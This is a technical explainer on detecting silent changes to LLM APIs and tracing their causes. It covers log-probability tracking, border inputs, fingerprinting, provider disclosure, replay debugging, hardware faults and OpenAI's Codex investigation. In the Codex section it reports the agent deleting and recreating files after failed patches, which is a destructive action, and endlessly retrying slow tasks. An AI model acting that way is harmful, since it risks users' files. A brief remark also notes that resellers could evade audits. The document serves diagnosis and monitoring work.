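Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to test for a change with very short requests. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of up to 20 candidates. The numbers fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, because of batching and differences between machines, so the researchers repeat the request and average the results. Their statistic is

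S = (1/m) × Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where m is the number of different tokens, āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the old sample and b̄ᵢ is its average in the new one. If a token is missing from one response's list, they use the lowest value in that list instead.

Here is an invented example with three tokens:

| Token | Old average | New average | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.51 | −0.60 | 0.09 |
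| B | −1.61 | −1.39 | 0.22 |
| C | −2.30 | −2.41 | 0.11 |

S is (0.09 + 0.22 + 0.11) / 3 = 0.14. The probability of token A has gone from 60% to 55%, B from 20% to 25%, and C from 10% to 9%. A user would be unlikely to notice these changes.

A permutation test shows whether 0.14 is more than chance would produce. Suppose there are ten responses from each date. The tester randomly splits all 20 into two groups of ten, calculates S, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least 0.14. If the log probabilities normally fluctuate by only 0.02, hardly any splits will reach 0.14, because each group mixes old and new responses. If they normally fluctuate by 0.5, many splits will reach it, so the difference is no evidence of a change.

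To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered copies of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned some copies on as little as one example, removed some of the weights from others, and added random noise to others. They then compared log-probability tracking with the model equality test and with a set of 100 algebra questions. The detection score in the table is the chance that a test rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The cost is for one round of requests an hour at GPT-4.1 prices.

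| Method | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality test | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The algebra test's overall score was close to tracking's, and their uncertainty ranges overlap, but tracking was much better at detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra test needed one in 16 to be removed and the model equality test needed half. Tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one of the models, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

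The method is so sensitive that many of the changes it detects will make no practical difference. Chauvin and colleagues also do not try to separate the causes, and new weights, a different system prompt, a changed numerical routine or another set of GPUs can all raise S. They argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, whatever its origin, because it can affect reproducibility. They suggest using their method as an alarm that prompts closer investigation.

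### What happened on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues applied the method to 189 endpoints from ten providers. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They sent each endpoint a request every hour for up to several months and collected more than 1.7 million responses. Each hour, they compared two neighbouring windows of 24 responses. They flagged a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means token probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule ignores many smaller changes.

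They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been only 35 separate events. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the published weights are fixed. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

These changes are only suspected, because the researchers had no record of what the providers had done. They wrote to four providers about earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The graphs sometimes give clues about what changed. On one endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change in how the software converts text to tokens. On another,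 a different token became the most probable.

Behaviour can also change without showing on the graph. The method covers only endpoints that return log probabilities, which were 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. It also checks only the first token after a one-letter prompt, which would stay the same if a provider shortened answers by changing how readily the model stops. The test would also miss a fault that appears only in long conversations or in a harness that it bypasses.

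Monitors can also miss rare faults. Suppose a router sends 0.8% of requests to bad servers, as Anthropic's did in early August 2025. A monitor that sends 24 requests a day has only an 18% chance of reaching a bad server on a given day. Even if one request does, the other 23 will dominate the day's average.

### Prompts on which the model is undecided

Most endpoints return no log probabilities, but a tester can get similar information from text by choosing the right prompts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", prompts on which the two most probable first tokens are practically tied. These near-ties make answers unstable at low temperatures, and the paper's method, B3IT, uses them to detect changes.

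A case with two tokens shows why a tie is so useful. If the scores of the tokens differ by Δ, the probability of the first one at temperature T is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

In a tie, Δ is 0 and p is 50% at any temperature. Suppose a small update raises Δ to 0.02. At a temperature of 1, p rises to only 50.5%, which would take tens of thousands of samples to detect. At 0.01, it rises to 88%. If Δ had started at 1, the model would pick the first token practically every time at 0.01, both before and after the update. The researchers prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes ever easier to detect if the top tokens are tied, and almost impossible to detect if they are not.

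To find such prompts, B3IT sends many very short inputs three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Exact ties are common enough in practice, although they should be extremely rare; the likely reasons are rounding and the random effects of batching. B3IT found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. It then records 50 answers to each selected prompt as a reference, and later checks five prompts with three new answers each.

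Using several prompts prevents many false alarms. If an unchanged model picks each of two tokens half the time, it gives the same token three times in a row in 25% of checks, which looks the same as a broken tie. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

In tests on altered versions of nine open-weight models, B3IT reached a detection score of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. At the same price, a version of the model equality test that the researchers had adapted to a temperature of zero scored 0.61. The $2.20 isn't directly comparable with the $0.14 for log-probability tracking, because it covers a complete test of 15 requests every hour, while the $0.14 covers a single request an hour.

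The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. They could match one to a public record, which showed that the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion on January 29, 2026. This match confirms that the method can detect a real replacement, but the other seven changes remain unexplained. Border inputs are specific to a model, so the tester may need to find new ones after a change. The method doesn't work if the provider hides the first tokens the model writes, as happened on two endpoints that concealed the model's reasoning.

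### Behavioural fingerprints

A fixed set of prompts makes it easier to compare many endpoints over a long period. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a service that works this way. Every few hours it sends an endpoint 800 short requests and represents the answers as vectors, which together form the endpoint's fingerprint. It compares each new fingerprint with a reference one, using the distances between answers and a permutation test. It uses a statistical method designed for repeated testing to combine the evidence from successive comparisons, and starts a new reference after each detected change.

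The researchers tested the service on a model they hosted themselves. When they switched to a different model family, a newer version, other serving software or 8-bit weights, the service detected each change at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The tests cover only a few examples of each kind of change, and most of the researchers belong to the organisation that runs the service.

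A detected change can reveal little about its cause. In December 2025, the service flagged a change in a model hosted by a company called Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved to another hardware provider. The model's weights apparently had not changed. The new hardware was not necessarily defective, since healthy chips of different types can round numbers differently.

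Some endpoints vary too constantly for it to make sense to speak of a single change. In November 2025, nearly every new fingerprint of the model Kimi K2 at the host DeepInfra counted as a change, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, was stable throughout. Leshin and colleagues note that providers may spread requests over different kinds of machine, which makes it harder to distinguish a change from constant variation.

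A tester with no earlier fingerprint of an endpoint can compare it with a trusted one that is supposed to serve the same model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this method to check companies that resell access to other firms' models. Their test asks the model to make five simple choices, such as picking a number or colour from a list, 50 times each. It then compares how often each answer occurs, since this differs between models. On 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test clearly separated each model from the other 15. For the four models whose costs the researchers report, one audit cost less than five cents, and collecting the 5,000 reference answers, which is done only once, cost under a dollar.

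The same test also reacts strongly to changes in settings. It flagged DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time when the model was instructed to answer in lowercase or in JSON, a structured data format, although the model was the same. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, and always passed under some larger ones. Miao and colleagues therefore say that their test alone can't show whether a difference comes from another model or from the software around it. A reseller could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

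### What providers disclose

If providers published a complete record of their changes, outsiders would need these methods mainly to check that record. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard measures how close providers come to publishing one. Its 29 questions, worth 37 points in total, cover topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations. The nine model providers scored 16.4 on average, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

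None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to match the model they were using to its published evaluation. The evaluations were often extensive, and seven providers published numerical safety results. But most of the published evaluations name a family of models instead of a particular snapshot. The GPT-5 report, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a snapshot with a date in its name, and the report doesn't connect the two. Anthropic came closest, because it named the snapshot it had evaluated. But some of its results on dangerous capabilities came from other internal versions, and outsiders still couldn't confirm which version the API was serving.

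Eight of the nine providers kept a change log, but these logs usually covered new models and prices well and changes to existing models much less. Six providers had terms of service that forbade benchmarking or could plausibly do so through a ban on competing uses. An outsider who notices a change may therefore find no record of it and may risk losing access by testing for it.

More precise disclosure seems technically possible. Replicate, one of seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall also examined, identifies each deployed version by a hash, a code calculated from its contents. Someone who has noted the hash can request the same version later, but must still trust the company to run it.

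The scorecard has several limits. One person did the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the providers independently, so we don't know how closely two raters would agree. Meta's API was open only to some users for part of the period, which made several of its answers hard to check. The totals also depend on how many points each question carries and which questions apply. OpenAI has one point more than Cohere, but Cohere has a slightly higher percentage because two of the points didn't apply to it. Most importantly, the scorecard measures public disclosure, not stability, so a provider that changes its models every week could score well by documenting each change.

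## Which tests separate one cause from another?

The symptom alone is a poor guide to why a model's behaviour has changed, because different causes can produce the same symptom. A misconfiguration at Anthropic made answers switch language halfway through, and so did flipped bits in experiments by Huang and colleagues. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), by Tibo and OpenAI's Codex team, reports that Codex switched to Korean because of a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. A Chinese document in the context might also make a model switch language, without any fault.

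Many different software faults can produce the same symptom. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 70 resolved bugs in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving open-weight models. Each bug made the output worse without an error message. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a lower benchmark score. The causes lay in the serving logic (30.6%), the code that defines the model (25.5%), low-level numerical routines (24.5%) and rounding (19.4%). One bug lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on one benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong explanations. The software had limited every layer to nearby tokens, when only some layers should have had that limit.

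To find the cause, someone has to rerun the failing request and exchange one part of the system at a time.

### What the logs must contain

A replay needs a record of everything that could have affected the answer:

- the full context, as the exact tokens the model received
- the raw events from which the harness built that context, such as the user's messages, tool results, stored notes and retrieved pages
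- the versions of the harness, the serving software and the weights (an alias isn't enough)
- the settings, including temperature, reasoning effort and any experiment the user was part of
- the random seed, so that the software can repeat the same draws
- the route the request took and the size of its batch
- the identity of every chip that worked on the request

The test needs the raw events because the saved context already contains the harness's mistakes. Suppose a new version of the harness drops an instruction from the conversation. If an engineer sends the saved context through the old version, the instruction is still missing and the model still fails, so the engineer would wrongly conclude that the harness wasn't responsible. The old version has to rebuild the context from the original messages.

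Logging the probability of each token the model chose also helps. An engineer can later feed the saved answer back in and recalculate these probabilities without any random draws. If a strange token had a probability of 40% in the original run and 0.001% in the replay, something that affects the probabilities differed between the two runs. If it had a probability of 0.001% both times, the code that selects tokens is more likely to be at fault, although very unlikely tokens are occasionally chosen by chance.

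### The replay, step by step

Suppose a coding assistant has been instructed never to edit a certain configuration file, but since Tuesday it has sometimes edited it. An engineer with full access could proceed as follows.

1. Save the request and its logs before anyone continues the conversation or the logs expire, and work only on copies.
2. Repeat the request unchanged, say 100 times with new random seeds. If the assistant edits the file in 30 runs, 30% is the rate to compare with every later result. If it never does, the true rate is probably below 3%. The original failure may then have been bad luck, a transient hardware fault or the effect of something missing from the logs, so this result rules out very little.
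3. Ask the same question in a fresh session, without the earlier turns or stored notes. If the failure rate stays at 30%, the conversation isn't needed to produce the failure. If the failure disappears, the old text contributed to it, but a fault elsewhere may have put that text there or may need a long conversation to appear.
4. Restore the old harness and let it rebuild the original context from the raw events. If the rate falls to its level before Tuesday, say 2%, the failure depends on the change to the harness. If it stays at 30%, that change can't be the only cause.
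5. Bring back the current harness and restore the old serving software, using the saved tokens as input. A fall to 2% points to a change in routing, numerical routines or token selection.
6. Bring back the current serving software and load the old snapshot. A fall to 2% means that the failure depends on the new weights.
7. Bring back the current snapshot and move the request to another device of the same type, then return it to the first device. If the failure occurs only on the first device, and the software and settings on both are identical, the hardware is the main suspect.

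The engineer puts the current version back after each test so that each test differs from the failing system in only one part. It also helps to run the request on the complete old system before step 4. If the assistant edits the file just as often there, the behaviour isn't new for this request, and restoring individual parts won't explain it. If the old system edits the file less often but no single part brings back the old rate, several changes may be involved.

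The number of runs needed to compare two versions depends on how often the request fails. The formula for comparing two success rates gives about 33 runs of each version to distinguish a failure rate of 30% from one of 5%, but about 760 to distinguish 3% from 1%. Engineers therefore try to shorten the request to one that fails more often. Developers did this in more than 60% of the cases that Gu and colleagues studied, and they switched individual settings on and off about as often.

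Once the engineer knows which part is responsible, there may still be many releases between the old version and the new one. Testing the middle release shows which half contains the change, and the engineer can then halve the range again. With 100 releases, about seven tests are enough, provided the failure persisted in every release after it first appeared.

The order of the steps is a matter of convenience. The conversation and harness come early because they determine the input to everything else. The device comes last because comparing two chips gives a clear result only if both run the same software. If the logs already show that every failure came from one server, it makes sense to start there.

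### Finding a fault inside the serving software

If step 5 points to the serving software, the specific cause still has to be found. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study that identified 28 types of root cause among 929 bugs in five serving programs. More than 35% of the bugs led to wrong outputs, hangs or other problems that don't crash the program.

Ekka, the system Gu and colleagues built, runs the same request through the suspect program and through a slower reference program that is known to work. It then compares the intermediate results of each component. Because rounding makes healthy programs differ too, Ekka calculates the ratio

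R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

where X_T is a component's output in the suspect program, X_R is the corresponding output in the reference program, and Y_R is the reference output at full precision. The double bars measure the overall size of a difference, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If rounding moves the reference output by 0.020 and the suspect output by 0.021, R is about 1. If the suspect output is off by 0.2, R is about 10. In the researchers' tests, 99% of healthy components scored below about 1.4, while faulty ones scored between 3.13 and 1,094. Since an error spreads to later components, Ekka looks for the first component after which the ratio stays high.

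On 17 known bugs, Ekka listed the faulty component among its top three suspects in 80% of first attempts, at a cost of about $30 per case. General-purpose coding agents given the same bug reports did at least 28 points worse. Developers also confirmed Ekka's diagnoses of four open bugs, although one of these is also among the 17. The researchers chose bugs they could reproduce with reasonable effort, so the success rate on harder cases is probably lower. Ekka also needs a reference program without the same bug, and the researchers consider it less suitable for timing problems and corrupted hardware.

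### Testing the hardware

Comparing results bit for bit is the strongest test for a faulty chip. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes running models in dozens of set-ups. In nearly all of them, repeated runs gave identical results when the settings stayed fixed, and the differences between set-ups were consistent. So if two chips of the same type run the same program on the same batch and get different results, one of them is probably defective.

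A test for a faulty GPU has to keep everything else the same, which is difficult. Zheng and colleagues found that running a training job on a different number of GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did. Their diagnosis system at ByteDance therefore repeats the original job with the same data, the same calculations and the same order of messages between machines. It compares a suspect group of GPUs with a healthy one and looks for the first result that differs. Fixing the order of operations in training changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and reduced debugging time by 70%.

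Even an exact replay can miss a bad chip. Among ByteDance's defective GPUs, the share of replays that produced an error ranged from 100% to one in 100 million. If a chip fails in a small share p of replays, a tester needs about 3/p replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. That is 300 replays for a chip that fails 1% of the time and 300 million for one that fails once in 100 million.

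Most suspicions of a hardware fault turn out to be wrong. During training of the models described in Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums of each chip's intermediate results. About 0.25% of steps were repeated, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption.

Three quicker checks can help, but a chip may pass all three and still be faulty. One is to compare checksums of the weights, which are short codes calculated from all of them. If the code for the copy in a chip's memory differs from the code for the released file, the chip holds the wrong snapshot or a damaged copy. The comparison doesn't test the chip's arithmetic, and it can't reveal damage from training, because the released file would contain the same damage.

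Device error counters record the memory errors that the hardware detects. At ByteDance, these counts did not correlate with silent errors, and the defective GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds and status records also looked normal.

A known-answer test has the chip repeat a calculation whose result is known, but it can miss a defect that affects only certain operations or numbers. Zheng and colleagues examined four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication. All four gave correct results in bfloat16 and float16, so a test using only those formats would have missed all four faults. Rerunning the failing request is usually a better test. A chip that fails a test in one number format may still have computed the suspect answer correctly in another.

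Operators can also run the row-sum check on matrix products while the model is running. Because of rounding, the check needs a tolerance, which misses small errors if it is too wide and causes false alarms if it is too narrow. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) examines how to choose it. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem for models that calculate with whole numbers, where the check can be exact. The method also keeps a record for each device, so an operator can withdraw a chip whose error rate rises above that of the rest of the fleet. But a fault in the checking calculation can still raise a false alarm.

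### The evidence for each cause

| Cause | Onset | In a fresh session | Spread across machines | Reproducibility | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation or memory | During a conversation, or after the product saves a note | Disappears, unless a stored note carries it over | Same on all | High with the saved context | Removing the text or note |
| Connected data | When a document, index or tool changes | Persists if the question uses the same data | Same on all | High with the saved results | Restoring the old data |
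| Input shift | Usually gradual | Individual requests behave as before | Same on all | Old requests get the old answers | Reweighting removes it from the average |
| Harness | With a product release or experiment | Usually persists, but some bugs need an old session | Follows the product version | High if the raw events are available | Restoring the old harness |
| Serving software | With a release, setting or change in load | Usually persists | Servers with the same version or setting | May depend on batch and route | Restoring the old software or setting |
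| Weights | With a new snapshot, gradually if the release is staged | Usually persists | All machines with that snapshot | Similar failure rate on each | Restoring the old snapshot |
| Lasting hardware defect | At any time, often getting worse | Persists if requests reach the same device | One device | From every replay to almost none | Replacing the device |
| Transient hardware fault | At a single moment | Usually disappears | One device | None, unless it damaged stored data | Nothing needed, or reloading the damaged data |

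No single column is enough to identify a cause. A problem that occurs on only one type of chip can still be a software fault. When Gu and colleagues chose bugs for their tests, they had to leave out five that required Nvidia's Blackwell chips and two that required ROCm, AMD's software for its own GPUs.

A problem that goes away without a repair isn't necessarily a hardware fault either. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified 156 serious incidents at Microsoft over three months. They attributed about 60% to the software that runs the models. In 48% of all incidents, engineers only monitored the problem or took no action, typically because it was temporary or the system recovered by itself. Most of these incidents were errors and time-outs, so the figures may not hold for changes in what a model writes.

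### How much a failure on one server proves

The results of these tests can be combined with Bayes' rule:

P(cause | result) = P(cause) × P(result | cause) / Σ P(c) × P(result | c), summed over all causes c

The numbers in this example are invented. Before any test, an engineer puts the probability that software is the cause at 55%, context at 23%, weights at 20% and hardware at 2%. The engineer then finds that a request fails on one server and succeeds on another. A hardware defect has a 90% chance of producing this result. A software fault has a 5% chance, because most such faults affect every server with the same version. Context and weights each have a 1% chance, because both servers received the same text and loaded the same snapshot.

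For hardware, 0.02 × 0.9 is 0.018. The four products add up to 0.0498, so the probability of a hardware fault has risen from 2% to 0.018 / 0.0498, or about 36%. A software cause is still more likely. For instance, the two servers might have different settings, or only one might have received the latest release.

The engineer now installs identical software on both servers, and the failure stays with the same device. With the same likelihoods as before, the probability of a hardware fault rises to about 92%.

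| Cause | Before the tests | Likelihood of each result | After the first result | After the second result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 55% | 0.05 | 55% | 8% |
| Context | 23% | 0.01 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Weights | 20% | 0.01 | 4% | 0.1% |
| Hardware | 2% | 0.9 | 36% | 92% |

Using the same likelihoods twice assumes that the two results are independent once the cause is known, which is doubtful for software faults. A software fault that passed the first test probably affects a single server, as an outdated driver would, and a new copy of the serving software might not replace the driver. If 30% of such faults also passed the second test, the probability of a hardware fault would be only 66%. Moving the chip to another machine would help separate the two causes, because the driver would stay on the original machine.

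The result also depends on the starting probabilities, which an operator can estimate from past incidents. If hardware had started at 0.2% instead of 2%, it would have ended at about 53%, not 92%. In Ranganathan and colleagues' data, faulty machines caused about six of the 156 incidents, or 4%. Google's 6% applies to training steps that already looked suspicious. Neither figure can simply replace the 2%.

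### Several causes at once

Swapping one part at a time works best when a single change caused the failure. Suppose two independent faults make a request fail in 10% and 20% of runs, or 28% when both are present. Repairing the first lowers the rate to 20% and repairing the second lowers it to 10%, so each repair helps but neither restores the old behaviour. The engineer should therefore compare each result with the failure rate from before the behaviour changed, instead of stopping at the first improvement.

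Two changes can also hide each other's effects. Suppose a new system prompt and a new snapshot each make answers too short. Restoring only the old prompt or only the old snapshot doesn't help, because the other change still shortens the answers, so both changes look harmless. Restoring the complete old system and then adding the new parts one by one avoids this problem.

Other failures need two changes together, as in these invented failure rates:

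| | Old snapshot | New snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Old system prompt | 2% | 2% |
| New system prompt | 2% | 20% |

When two changes cause a problem only in combination, reversing either one fixes it, so an engineer who tests only one will blame that one. Anthropic writes that its length instruction for Claude Code hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". In such a case it makes little sense to look for a single real cause, and the company can reverse whichever change is easier. Ten changes can combine in 1,024 ways, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Engineers have to pick the likely combinations, such as changes that affect the same part of the context.

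These combinations tend not to show up in incident statistics. When several factors contributed to an incident, Ranganathan and colleagues assigned it to the one that came first in the incident summary. A second round of labelling agreed with the first in about 90% of the incidents checked, which shows that people applied the rule consistently, but an incident could still have had more than one cause.

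A rollback can also stop the symptoms without removing the fault. Restoring Anthropic's old token-selection code, which worked around a compiler bug, would stop the failures, but the bug would remain and the failures could return the next time the code was rewritten.

### Faults that disappear during debugging

Some faults depend on a program's timing, which changes when engineers use tools to observe the program. When Zheng and colleagues recorded detailed intermediate results on two defective GPUs, the error rates fell and new errors appeared. The behaviour of Anthropic's compiler bug also changed when debugging tools were on.

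Lighter checks disturb the program less but give less information. In ByteDance's tests, comparing results only when GPUs communicated could identify the faulty GPU but not the calculation that went wrong, and it slowed training by 4.3%. Checking after every layer slowed training by 36.6%, and checking after every operation slowed it by 684%. ByteDance therefore uses light checks to find the suspect group, then examines that group more closely. An engineer should also measure the failure rate with the debugging tools on and off. If the rate differs, a clean run with the tools on is weak evidence that the fault has gone.

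### New software on new hardware

A provider may introduce a new snapshot and a new type of chip on the same day. If the new snapshot runs only on new chips and the old snapshot only on old ones, an engineer can't tell from the logs which change altered the answers, no matter how many requests were logged. The engineer has to run the new snapshot on an old chip and the old snapshot on a new chip. If old chips don't support the new snapshot's number format, a direct comparison is impossible, and the next best option is to check against a reference program.

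If the difference follows the new chips, the engineer should try several of them. If it appears on all of them, it suggests different rounding or a bug in the software for that type of chip. If it appears on only one, it suggests a defect in that chip.

Testing whether a repair worked requires the same care. Ranganathan and colleagues excluded maintenance periods from their measurements and checked that no other fix or increase in capacity had happened at the same time.

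### When engineers can't see the failing request

Privacy rules may stop engineers from reading the conversation that went wrong, as happened at Anthropic in 2025. The provider can ask the user to share it. The provider can also record each request's versions, route, batch size and device without its text, which is often enough to show that the failures share a server or release. If the rules allow automatic processing, software could replay the request in a protected environment and report only the failure rates.

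Each of these options has a drawback. Users who submit conversations may not be typical, and metadata can't show that a document in the context caused the problem. A test request that engineers write may lack the detail that triggers the fault. If the provider has deleted the text, it may be unable to find the cause of a single failure.

### How far an outside user can get

A user can test whether the conversation caused the change by starting a new session with memory switched off. They can often test the harness too, by changing its settings, running an older version or sending a request directly to the API.

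Users can't separate the remaining causes by themselves because they can't load the old serving software, choose a chip or see which other requests share their batch. Even if an API lets them fix the random seed, the answers can differ because the batch has changed. Trying the same snapshot through another cloud service may make a fault disappear, but this changes the serving software, the route and the hardware at once.

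With an open-weight model, a developer can also run the published weights on their own machine, using the same context and settings as the host. If the host's answers are consistently worse, the published weights aren't the cause. The host might have quantized the model, introduced a bug or used a faulty chip, and only the host can find out which.

Users can still help a provider with its own replay. Anthropic says that people who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the Claude Code problems. An API request number is especially useful in such a report because the provider can use it to find the logs.

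## How did OpenAI investigate the reported decline of Codex?

In autumn 2025, users increasingly complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had got worse around September 15, when the company launched GPT-5-Codex, a new model for it. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user found Codex "almost unusable even for the smallest tasks", and others wrote that it kept hanging.

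On October 31, Tibo and the Codex team reported that OpenAI's own use of Codex and its main product figures showed no immediate sign of a decline. Internal use was weak evidence because staff had not been using exactly the same setup as customers. About 40% of OpenAI's employees used Codex in August 2025, according to company figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*.

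Users might also have noticed a difference even if nothing was broken, because OpenAI had designed GPT-5-Codex to adjust its effort to the task. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) compares it with GPT-5 on requests from OpenAI employees. The new model used 93.7% fewer tokens in the 10% of turns with the least generated text, and spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing in the 10% with the most. Someone who switched models might have found it careless on small tasks and slow on large ones. OpenAI's changelog also lists automatic compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary, as new on the day the model came out, so the date of the first complaints can't show whether the model or the harness was responsible.

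### One week of checks

OpenAI announced its plan on Friday, October 24, and published its findings a week later. The day after the announcement, it released a version of Codex with a better feedback command. Engineers could then trace a reported conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that had run the model. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

Such reports are useful only when compared with each server group's share of traffic. A group that handles 10% of requests should account for about 10% of the bad reports if it is no worse than the others, so a share of 30% would be a reason to test it. The new command was also introduced too late to trace the conversations that had started the complaints in September.

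OpenAI moved all its staff to the setup that customers used. It also removed more than 60 feature flags and began removing 80 more. A feature flag is a switch that turns a piece of code on or off, often for only some users, so with fewer flags, two people using the same version are more likely to get the same behaviour. But if one of the flags had caused the problem, removing that flag could have fixed it without anyone learning the cause.

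The engineers ran evaluations on each type of hardware and on every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards. They also trained statistical models to relate hourly user retention (presumably whether people kept using Codex) to features of users' requests. These features included the model, software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription. Meanwhile, a small team spent the whole week proposing causes and testing them one by one.

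Most of these methods look for patterns across many users, whereas a replay starts from one failing request. Looking for patterns made sense because OpenAI didn't yet know which requests, if any, had got worse.

### The older hardware

The evaluations showed slight performance problems on some of OpenAI's older hardware, and the retention analysis gave this result some support. OpenAI removed that hardware from its fleet.

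The evidence is hard to judge because Tibo and the team published no scores, test sizes or number of machines. In a comparison of several types of hardware, one will come last by chance even if they are all equally good. The retention analysis makes chance a less likely explanation because it used different data. But people may have left sooner because the older machines were slower, or because those machines served a different mix of users.

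OpenAI doesn't say whether the older hardware was faulty or only different, for example in its rounding or its software. Comparing individual machines of the same type would have helped settle this, but OpenAI describes only a comparison between types. Withdrawing the machines would protect customers in either case, so it doesn't show which it was.

### Compaction

When a conversation has nearly filled the model's context window, Codex asks the model to summarise it, clears the context and starts again with the summary as the first message. The model no longer has anything the summary left out. The next time the window fills up, the model summarises a text that already begins with a summary. If each summary kept 90% of the important details, 73% would be left after three summaries.

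OpenAI found that a growing share of sessions used compaction, and its evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. This finding fits a gradual decline that many people would notice better than the other findings do, but OpenAI gave no figures for either trend. Sessions with many compactions may also involve harder tasks, so a fair test would run the same task with different numbers of compactions. OpenAI doesn't say whether its evaluations did this. Without compaction, users would have had to start a new session and explain the task again, which has its own drawbacks.

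It isn't clear why more sessions were using compaction. Turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady for several weeks, so conversations had apparently not become longer. More users may have installed a version with automatic compaction, or the two trends may cover different periods.

Users were also connecting more tools through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside programs. Tool descriptions take up space in the context, so the extra tools may have contributed to the increase in compaction. Based on its evaluations, OpenAI recommended simple setups and short, focused conversations, but it didn't estimate how much of the decline the extra tools explained.

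OpenAI changed its software to avoid summaries of summaries and added a warning that long conversations and repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. The release notes for version 0.54 list the new "compactor 2" and the warning.

### Bugs and editing habits

The bug in Codex's constrained sampling, the code that keeps output in a required format, produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from. As a result, the model sometimes changed language partway through its final answer. In the example OpenAI published, an English explanation of some code ends with a sentence in Korean that continues the technical advice.

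This cause has the strongest evidence in the investigation, because engineers found a specific mistake in the code and then connected the reported cases to it. OpenAI said the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. That is far too few to explain a general decline, although a heavy Codex user could still have seen the bug.

OpenAI also found two model behaviours that could cause problems. Codex changes files with the apply_patch tool. When a patch failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which can lose the file if something interrupts the process in between. In a few of the reported sessions, the model also kept retrying slow tasks with longer and longer time limits. OpenAI didn't say how common either behaviour was.

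OpenAI had already tried to use the system prompt to change how the model edited files. On September 30, according to OpenAI's *Commit graph* (2025), a log of changes to Codex's code, it added instructions to use apply_patch because an estimated 22% of edits were using something else. The release notes for version 0.44 show that OpenAI soon withdrew the instructions. On November 6, as part of the remedy, it released a new version of GPT-5-Codex under the same name to make file edits more reliable and destructive actions rarer.

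Several other checks found no cause for the decline:

| What the team examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Versions of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards | No decline reported; version 0.45 performed equally well with about 10% fewer tokens |
| Two months of prompt changes | No contribution to a decline |
| Web search | No contribution to a decline |
| More than 100 code changes to the API and its libraries, and the tokens that different API versions sent to the model | Two extra newline characters around the tool descriptions, which the team judged harmless |
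| Errors in setting the working directory | No change |
| Response times | No general slowdown; a caching problem could add 50 milliseconds to a request |

The two newlines could still have changed individual answers where two tokens were almost equally likely. OpenAI concluded that the newlines didn't affect performance, but it published no test results to support this.

### The library-path bug

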